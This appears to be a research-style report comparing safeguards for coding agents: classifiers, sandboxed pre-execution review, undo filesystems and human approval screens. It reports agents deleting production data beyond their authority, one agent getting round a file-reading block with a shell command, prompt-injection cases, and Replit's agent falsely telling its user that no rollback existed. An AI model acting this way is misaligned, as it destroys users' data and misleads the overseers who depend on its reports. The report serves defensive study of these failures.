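The classifier's instructions distinguish between what the user authorized and what would merely help with the task. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the user never identified that job. It should also block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other keys.

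PocketOS's agent did something similar. It made a call to delete a volume during a session about staging, and the user had sent no message about deleting anything. A classifier like this one would have had a good chance of blocking the call from that context, even without information that the volume held production data.

### How many dangerous actions it misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user wanted.

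| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces needless blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which got through. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

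In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each rewording made the classifier worse overall.

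Auto mode would probably also allow all 240 changes to backup retention, because the engineer asked for them and the old values would appear only in tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive.

### Software and people reviewing the same commands

For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). The published figures imply this breakdown:

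| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If commands had needed approval from both reviewers, the two would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. In the cost rule for deciding when to ask, this is a fall in d, the share of errors that the reviewer catches. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways.

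The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that software would outperform an engineer reviewing a good draft. The testers worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. They saw a command, without a comparison of old and new values or a count of deleted backups. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of the same announcement's claims about prompt injection, and the comparison with people needs it just as much.

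The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### A second product, and a survey that found none

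*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI has built for its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can use. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. The paper calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

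In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3, so the user had to answer 3 questions instead of 720. In a separate test, the reviewer rejected 90.3 percent of invented overeager actions. The figure for auto mode was 83 percent, but the two companies used different cases, so we can't tell from these figures which reviewer is better.

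Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer should be separate from the agent because training an agent to finish tasks can lead it to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer has only one job, so its decisions are also easier to test.

These two products seem to contradict the survey by Wang and colleagues, which included Claude Code and Codex among its 21 systems but found no production system that uses a model to check actions against the user's request. The main explanation is timing, since the survey covers products only up to April 2026 and mentions neither feature. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode on 24 March, but only as a research preview for one type of subscription, and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April.

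A difference in definitions explains little of the conflict, because auto mode does judge actions against the user's request, although it also applies a list of actions to block. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) already called it the first deployed permission system for coding agents. The survey's zero therefore fairly described established products but missed a new one.

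The absence of products that use a software reviewer can no longer count as evidence that people are indispensable. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses one, became available to all users in July and became the default for several subscriptions in August. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists it as the standard starting mode in recent versions for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor. The survey's argument about missing context is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how many companies have deployed a software reviewer.

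### Running the command before judging it

A classifier that reads only a command can't tell what the command will do if the details are in another file. For example, "make migrate" runs whatever steps a project's files define under that name. It might update a database in one project and also delete three tables in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, present a system called Caper that runs the command first and then judges its effects:

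1. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Before each shell command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. Caper runs the command there with the network switched off. It records file changes and attempted connections, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of the important effects, such as deleted files, changed text and any reading of passwords. The typical report is under 1 kilobyte, compared with 62.5 for the full recording.
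4. A separate model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fit the task.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent gets the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In the migration example, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper's model blocked the command because it would delete data that had no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. Auto mode allowed the original command, which deleted the three tables.

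The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks in which an agent can easily cause harm, for example by leaking a password or deleting data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer that blocks the twin has made a mistake.

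| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (mostly fixed rules) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (safety model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (safety model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (safety model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS (agent sees and can undo its changes) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
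| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, since both used the same agent and the same reviewing model. The reviewing model came from OpenAI, however, so the results don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. YoloFS-Ext also suits Caper particularly well because it focuses on harm that the command's text doesn't reveal.

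YoloFS's results support having a separate reviewer. YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and relies on the agent to undo any damage. In 36 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those tasks ended in harm.

The report of observed effects mainly helps the reviewer avoid blocking safe tasks. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the files, few of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of their safe twins. With the observed effects, the same reviewer model blocked only 1 percent.

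Caper was no better than auto mode, however, at preventing data destruction, the kind of harm that matters most for production data. In SABER's data-destruction tasks, 14.3 percent ended in harm with Caper and 13.0 percent with auto mode. Caper's caution also lowered the share of all SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4 percent with no approval to 48.6 percent. Caper adds little expense or delay, at about two cents per task and three seconds per decision.

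A more basic problem is that Caper can restore only what is inside the container. The 240 databases are hosted by a provider, so with the network off, a command to change their backup retention would fail. The report would show an attempted connection but no deleted backups. Applying the same idea there would require the provider to offer a copy or a realistic dry run, or the gateway to compute an impact summary for the reviewing model. Wu and colleagues did not test either approach.

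### Shared mistakes and missing facts

One objection to software review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, for example, was a Claude model when Anthropic described it. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 10,000 actions wrong, and the reviewer misses 17 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, about 17 bad actions get through. If the reviewer instead misses every error the agent makes, all 100 get through.

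There is little direct evidence on how much these mistakes overlap. Code-review data discussed in Vaughan (2026) suggest that AI reviewers leave fewer comments on code from their own company's product than on code from another's, but fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors. Using a reviewer model from a different company than the agent's, as the Caper tests did, or giving the reviewer different information can reduce the risk. A human reviewer can also share the agent's mistake, for instance if both wrongly treat a volume as part of staging.

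Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. Auto mode reduces this risk by hiding tool results from its classifier, but the classifier then can't check whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up. Caper's reviewer does see tool results and is instructed to treat them only as evidence, but a model may not follow that instruction. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

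A better remedy is to give the reviewer facts from a source the agent doesn't control. Anthropic has started doing this in a small way, by giving the classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved code. For the retention request, the server would supply the old values and the list of legal holds.

Some facts aren't recorded in any system. Suppose a lawyer has told the engineer by phone to preserve one database's backups, and nobody has recorded the hold. Even a highly capable software reviewer can't look this up, but the engineer may remember the call when they see that database in a draft.

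Defenders of software review can reply that human review helps only if the right person sees the draft and makes the connection. Having the engineer state any limits at the start may be more reliable. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code never overstepped in their paired scenarios when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1 percent of them when the prompt did not. An upfront statement works for limits the engineer thinks of in advance, but the engineer may remember the phone call only when the database's name is on the screen.

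A company can also require a person to approve certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that tell Claude Code to ask the user take effect before the action reaches the classifier. A rule covering every change to retention would give the engineer a chance to remember the phone call, but the engineer would have to answer more questions.

In the announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than leave them to the classifier. That advice may be hard to follow in practice. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that has connected Claude Code to its core systems, including Salesforce and its Snowflake data platform. The company's platform engineering manager and most of his colleagues use auto mode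 in every session.

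## The case for undo and hard limits

People and classifiers both approve some dangerous changes. Some engineers therefore focus less on catching mistakes beforehand and more on limiting the damage. They want systems that can reverse most changes and block the few that nobody could repair. An agent on such a system rarely has to stop and ask for approval.

### Why designers prefer undo to warnings

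The argument for undo comes from interface design and is older than AI agents. Salon (2000) reported the designer Jef Raskin's observation that people quickly get used to questions like "Do you really want to empty your trash?" and, after a few of them, click OK out of habit, even when they should click Cancel. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, asked readers whether they had ever stopped at a confirmation box, realized their mistake and clicked No. He said he had never done so or seen anyone else do so.

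Raskin's son Aza made the argument in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He wrote that closing a window and clicking "Okay" become a single gesture, so people finish it before they have thought about the question. A louder warning only makes people want to get rid of it faster. A warning that nobody can dismiss by habit isn't much better. Guild Wars, for example, makes players type a character's name before deleting it, and he argued that this draws their attention to the typing and away from the decision. He preferred Gmail's design, which deletes an email at once and offers a link to undo the deletion.

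All three relied on everyday experience and gave no experimental results. The argument also fits agents imperfectly, because Raskin had in mind a person who notices a slip a second later, while someone who has left an agent running may not know that anything has changed. His readers added in the comments that undo gets complicated when several people edit the same data. One suggested collecting changes in a kind of shopping basket, effectively a draft, and applying them only at a "checkout".

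Hard limits come from access control, particularly the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent can't delete a database with a credential that lacks permission to do so, even if the agent misreads its instructions or follows an attacker's.

### Delays, copies and limits

Soft deletion hides an item at once but removes the data only after a delay. A database can do this with an extra column that marks a row as deleted. The software can undo the deletion by clearing the mark before a scheduled job removes the rows that are still marked.

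The delay has to apply to every way of deleting something. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer lost a volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the dashboard. At least one employee therefore knew about the gap before Railway closed it.

A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment so that engineers can return to it. A database branch gives the agent a separate version to change, so the agent can delete every table in the branch without affecting production. Neon, which provides Replit's databases, can create a branch from a past moment without copying all the data, because the branch shares stored data with the original until somebody changes it.

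Backups help only if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy them. They are safest with another provider, or at least in another account whose credentials the agent can't find. Even then, restoring yesterday's backup loses any changes customers have made since.

Other measures limit what an agent can change. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, as Abdelwahab explains, and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. A company can also give agents a read-only login by default and a separate one for writing. Another option is a cap on the number of rows one command may change. The server runs the command in a transaction, counts the changed rows, and rolls everything back if there are more than, say, 100. This catches a common mistake, an update with no condition, which changes every row in a table. But the cap doesn't measure harm, so a command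 that alters one very important row will pass.

A hard limit would suit the request to change retention on 240 databases. The provider could refuse to shorten retention on any database under legal hold, so nobody would have to spot the six in a list. People would still have to record each hold and write the rule. A ban on all reductions would be too strict for the other 54, because companies sometimes have good reasons to keep less data. The provider could apply the new setting to those at once but wait a week before deleting the old backups.

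### Which measures would have helped PocketOS

| Measure | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| 48-hour soft deletion in the API | Crane could have restored the volume himself |
| Recent backups under a separate login | Crane could have restored everything up to the last backup |
| A token that could change only domains | Railway would have refused the request |
| A read-only login for the agent | None, because the agent found a stronger token |
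| A database branch for the staging work | None, because the same token reached production |
| A cap on rows changed | None, because deleting a volume isn't a change to rows |

Soft deletion would have been the most dependable safeguard, because it works regardless of which program sends the request or which valid token it uses. A read-only login or a branch protects production only if the agent has no other way in, such as a forgotten token in a file. Even with soft deletion, PocketOS would have been down until Crane noticed the problem and restored the volume.

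Abdelwahab is too confident when he writes that the fixed list of Railway's newer tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. He also says that the agent built into Railway's dashboard stages all destructive operations for the user to review. But johanstivenrengifo reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that this agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyze a connection error. The post is unverified, and the customer may have approved the deletion without understanding it.

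### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent by building an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. By SaaStr's account, after nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but no code enforced the freeze. He also hadn't realized that the app used a single database for development and live data.

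The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back because the agent had "destroyed all database versions". This was false. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback includes database changes. Replit (2025) had also announced a way to go back through a project's history that May. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so its claim may have been a guess.

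A false claim like this can turn a recoverable mistake into a permanent one if the user believes it and does nothing until the saved history expires. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he now knows to challenge such statements. Showing the available restore points on the provider's own screen would be safer, because users wouldn't have to rely on the agent's description. PocketOS's founder also lacked this information. He didn't know that Railway kept offsite copies.

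Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company would separate development and production databases. Replit also restricted the agent to development by default and made restoring easier. SaaStr believes the separation would have prevented the deletion entirely, which another warning after the first eleven could not be expected to do. It was less impressed by a new planning-only mode, which lets users discuss ideas without risking changes but still doesn't enforce a freeze.

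### What went wrong in 290 reports

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from the 290 public reports of misused files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub, where programmers report software problems. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. A report can have several causes:

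| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failed | 147 | The software blocked a file-reading tool, so the agent read the file with a shell command |
| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 | A user turned off delete protection for a cleanup, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| Model chose a wrong action | 130 | The agent deleted files that the user wanted to archive |
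| User had turned on automatic approval | 80 | Nobody saw the command before it ran |
| Model didn't follow instructions | 56 | The agent skipped a rule it had acknowledged |
| Approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | A routine-looking setup command ran hidden code |
| Model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to leak a password |

In 38 of the 56 cases of unfollowed instructions, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the harness dropped an instruction when it shortened a long conversation, as happened with Yue's inbox. Some cases involve both. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its input.

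Among cases where the researchers could judge recovery, 40 percent could not be fully recovered, with total loss in 23 percent and partial loss in 17 percent. Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and only 31 percent were easy to repair. These figures probably make agents look more destructive than they are, because people who restore a file quickly have little reason to write about it. Still, they show that many people let agents work on files without a reliable way to undo the damage.

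### Holding changes back until the user commits

The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and finds files) built for agents. It sits between the agent and the real files:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the real file alone. The agent sees the new version and can keep working with it.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted.
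3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can reverse this step too.
4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Programmers already use Git, a version control system, to undo changes, but an agent can delete Git's history, and Git doesn't track files outside the project. YoloFS covers every file the agent can reach.

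Undo doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also blocks some accesses until the user allows them. By default, an agent needs approval to open files in the user's home folder. The approval prompt shows the file and the operation, whereas most coding agents show only a command. The user can save the answer as a rule for that file or folder. If nobody answers, YoloFS denies access.

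The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden, damaging side effect. One code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8, but in the other 3 it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of those 3, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and Claude took the deletion for normal behavior. The real files were still intact in all 11 cases because nobody had committed the changes.

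The eight-out-of-11 result comes from a small sample, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code. The agent also often left the damage in place in the Caper researchers' larger test. Neither result shows whether a user would have spotted the remaining damage before committing it.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. With YoloFS, it had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Codex had the same 0.4 average and succeeded every time. However, the researchers counted only interruptions that stopped the agent until the user responded, and not the final review, so YoloFS may have postponed some of the user's work without removing it.

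YoloFS's staging is itself a draft with one late confirmation. Its advantage over ordinary drafts is that the agent can build on its unconfirmed changes and see how they turn out. The disadvantage is that the user has to judge a whole session at once. One of the paper's speed tests ended with a commit of more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to read. A longer session also makes it more likely that somebody else has changed the same files, and YoloFS leaves such conflicts to other tools.

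### Noticing the mistake in time

With real undo, the change takes effect immediately and somebody has to notice the mistake before the chance to reverse it expires. The cost rule for asking can be adapted to this. If a change is wrong with probability p, the expected loss with undo is

p × [q × r + (1 − q) × L]

- q is the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time.
- r is the number of minutes it takes to reverse the change.
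- L is the number of minutes lost if nobody reverses it.

Suppose 1 percent of changes are wrong, reversing one takes 10 minutes, and an unreversed mistake wastes 600 minutes. With undo, the average time lost per change is 0.69 minutes if somebody notices 90 percent of mistakes in time, and 3.05 minutes if they notice only half. Without undo, the average is 2.3 minutes if a reviewer spends half a minute on each change and catches 70 percent of mistakes. With these numbers, undo is better if somebody notices more than about 63 percent of mistakes in time.

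Agents are poor at noticing damage they have caused. In the YoloFS study, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of the cases where its reaction was known. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83 percent of the cases with information on when they noticed, but the rate across all incidents is probably lower, because people can't report damage they haven't discovered.

A wrong number in a customer's record is harder to notice than a missing database and may go undetected for months. The time available for recovery also varies widely. Railway's 48 hours can run out over a weekend. Replit's *Data recovery* says customers can restore a production database to any moment in the past 7 days on one plan and 28 days on others.

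Backups also stop helping if an error goes unnoticed for too long. If an agent corrupts some prices in a database on Railway and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily backup contains the wrong prices. After three months, even the monthly backups do.

### What nobody can undo

Restoring a snapshot can't undo an action's effects on people outside the system. If an agent emails the wrong price to 5,000 customers, the company can't take those emails back. It can hold outgoing mail for an hour, but one of Aza Raskin's readers pointed out that delays annoy people who use email for urgent business.

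Once an email has gone out, the company can only send a correction. Engineers call this a compensating action, a new action meant to counteract an earlier one. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* shows developers how to give an agent a tool that saves documents and a compensating action that deletes them. Deleting a document doesn't help an employee who has already followed its bad advice. The example also requires approval before each save, so it uses undo in addition to confirmation.

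Disclosing data is even harder to undo. Leaked secrets account for 17 percent of the harmful operations in the YoloFS study. A company can cancel a leaked password, but it can't make a customer's medical history private again once a stranger has read it. For data like these, the company has to block the agent's access beforehand or require it to ask for approval first.

Harm can also occur before the data is restored. PocketOS got its database back too late for the customers who came to collect cars that Saturday. Wrong data can be worse than missing data, because people may make decisions based on it without any warning that it is wrong. If an agent wrongly marks 200 customers as behind on their payments, staff might refuse them credit that afternoon. An engineer can restore the records the next morning, but the customers may have gone elsewhere.

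### Undoing a bulk change after later edits

Suppose an agent wrongly sets the discount on 1,000 customer accounts to 10 percent. An engineer who notices within a minute can restore the old values. If each account has an independent 2 percent chance of being edited each day, people will have edited about 132 of them after a week and about 455 after a month.

The quickest remedy is to restore the whole database from a snapshot taken before the mistake, but this also removes every order, payment and new customer added since the snapshot. Neon warns its users about this loss and automatically keeps a copy of the database as it was before the restore, so engineers can recover the newer data by hand. According to Replit's documentation, restoring a database doesn't restore the app's code, so the code may refer to a column that no longer exists.

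Engineers generally can't merge the old and new versions automatically. Neon says there is no safe way to merge two databases that have changed separately. For example, if a car rental firm's last car is booked for Ann in one version and Bob in the other, no general rule can decide who gets it.

The alternative is to reverse the change account by account. The server needs a record of each account's old discount and the one the agent set. If the current discount is still the agent's 10 percent, the software restores the old one. Otherwise, somebody has changed it since, and a person should decide.

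Even this can go wrong. A salesperson may have seen the 10 percent, agreed it with the customer and left it alone, so the account looks untouched. Another may have added 5 points to the agent's 10, making 15 percent. If the discount was 20 percent before the mistake, that salesperson may have wanted 15 or 25 percent, and the record doesn't show which. Restoring the discounts also doesn't correct invoices that customers have already paid.

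## Do people catch bad changes when asked to confirm?

Engineers can't undo an email to 5,000 customers or the leak of a medical record, so those actions need a check beforehand. If a person does the checking, the value of the check depends on d, the share of bad changes that reviewers catch. The cost rule for deciding when to ask used 70 percent as an example. In tests with planted errors, reviewers have caught from about 5 percent to over 75 percent, depending on who they were and what they could see.

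### Four screens for the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* contains the most direct test of approval screens. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request gives a reviewer a reason to refuse, because the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

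The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them among four approval screens:

- The conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The second screen adds the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third adds the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent has done, in order of time.
- The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the log but organizes them around the outcome.

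The ledger follows four design principles. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, and it takes the details of the pending action from a trusted record instead of the agent's description. It combines the history and the action into one statement of the consequence, in this case that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It also links each claim to its supporting events so that the reviewer can check it. The screen never labels the action a violation, which leaves the judgment to the reviewer.

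Each volunteer made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. Half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

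From the first screen to the last, d, the share of bad requests that people refused, rose by 31 percentage points, from 45 percent to about 76 percent. Refusals of good requests rose by only 6 points, so the volunteers got better at telling the two apart, though some of the rise in d could come from people refusing more often when they see more detail. Decisions took twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and the volunteers rated the work as much more demanding.

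Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The evidence for the ledger's way of organizing them is weaker. Volunteers with the ledger approved 29 of 120 bad requests, and those with the log approved 39. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that the ledger lowered the approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The ledger also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain it. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

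The even split between good and bad requests makes these rates hard to apply at work. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, and reviewers with the ledger behave as the volunteers did. They would stop about 8 bad requests, refuse about 140 good ones, and spend around nine hours reviewing. Real reviewers would soon find that nearly all their refusals were mistakes and start approving more requests, including more of the bad ones.

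The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequences. In a real system, software has to work out the consequences, and the researchers tested their own monitor separately. The monitor records which files an agent built from which others, then compares the effect of the next action with the user's restriction. It raised an alert in 107 of 120 cases with a violation, reported that evidence was missing in 6, and missed 7. When the researchers let it block actions, it reduced attack runs that ended in an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

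No person took part in those tests, so the results support software review as much as they support confirmation. The monitor also needs the user's restrictions to work well. It caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 30 when the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction. It needs complete records too. With some records missing, it caught 51 of the 80 violations. It also blocked every case it couldn't settle, so agents completed only about 77 percent of the harmless runs.

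### What developers do at work

People who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are at work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about their habits in the past month. Of these, 64 percent said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

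Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions carefully. Among the careful code reviewers, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing an action is quite different from reviewing code, which a developer can return to later. An approval prompt interrupts other work and requires the developer to predict what a command will do.

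Developers who inspect diffs, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to databases and production settings without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That would support using drafts, but the survey can't show that diffs caused the more careful approval, because cautious people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to approve carefully.

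These are also self-reports, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. Bots and careless answers were also a serious problem, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions.

Usage records avoid the problem of self-reports. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who have used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the share is over 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts to when it stops.)

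Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the agent. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The records show that people watch some of the time, but not that they catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. Similarly, developers in the survey mostly step in because the agent has misunderstood the task (65 percent), and less often because it is about to run a risky or destructive command (34 percent). Watching seems to work best when a person has several minutes to notice that an agent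 is drifting in the wrong direction, whereas PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

This is less alarming for most work, because Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, although a Claude model made that classification from limited context. If the estimate is roughly right, watching agents and correcting their mistakes could be enough for nearly everything else, but the few irreversible actions would still need a check in advance. How well people can watch long tasks is less clear. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to leave the checking until the end.

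### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation and tiredness can explain why people approve things they would reject if they thought about them. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence. When an approval prompt looks the same each time and almost always concerns something harmless, reviewers pay less attention to it with each appearance. Approval fatigue is the combination of this decline and tiredness in a person who reviews an agent's actions.

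Many users then turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had turned off its permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect a reviewer even on the first draft, because a complete and confidently worded proposal looks as if somebody has already checked it. The reviewer may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, or follow the software despite contrary evidence on the screen.

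Both tendencies are partly sensible. If 999 of 1,000 proposals are right, approving all of them unread saves hours and lets through only one error. But the company employs the reviewer to catch that error, and better agents make this harder. Wu and colleagues cite psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain.

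Asking fewer questions should reduce habituation, but it won't help much with a reviewer who trusts the agent from the start. Habituation could explain why Anthropic's paid testers went from catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands to about 5 percent in long sessions. It doesn't easily explain why testers who had seen few prompts already missed about 83 percent, unless they brought the habit from earlier work. On these figures, asking reviewers far fewer questions could recover the 12 points lost during the session, but they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

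This weakens one argument for asking only about risky changes. Asking fewer questions saves time and may make reviewers somewhat more careful, but they may still need help to answer the remaining questions well.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

One way to help people is to give them a clearer account of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, a research prototype whose agents browse the web.

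In the first, people used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed this, but the cart contained two.

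For the third study, the researchers built a new display. It lists the task's requirements, marks each one as met, unknown or contradicted, states the agent's assumptions, and links all of these to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
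| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

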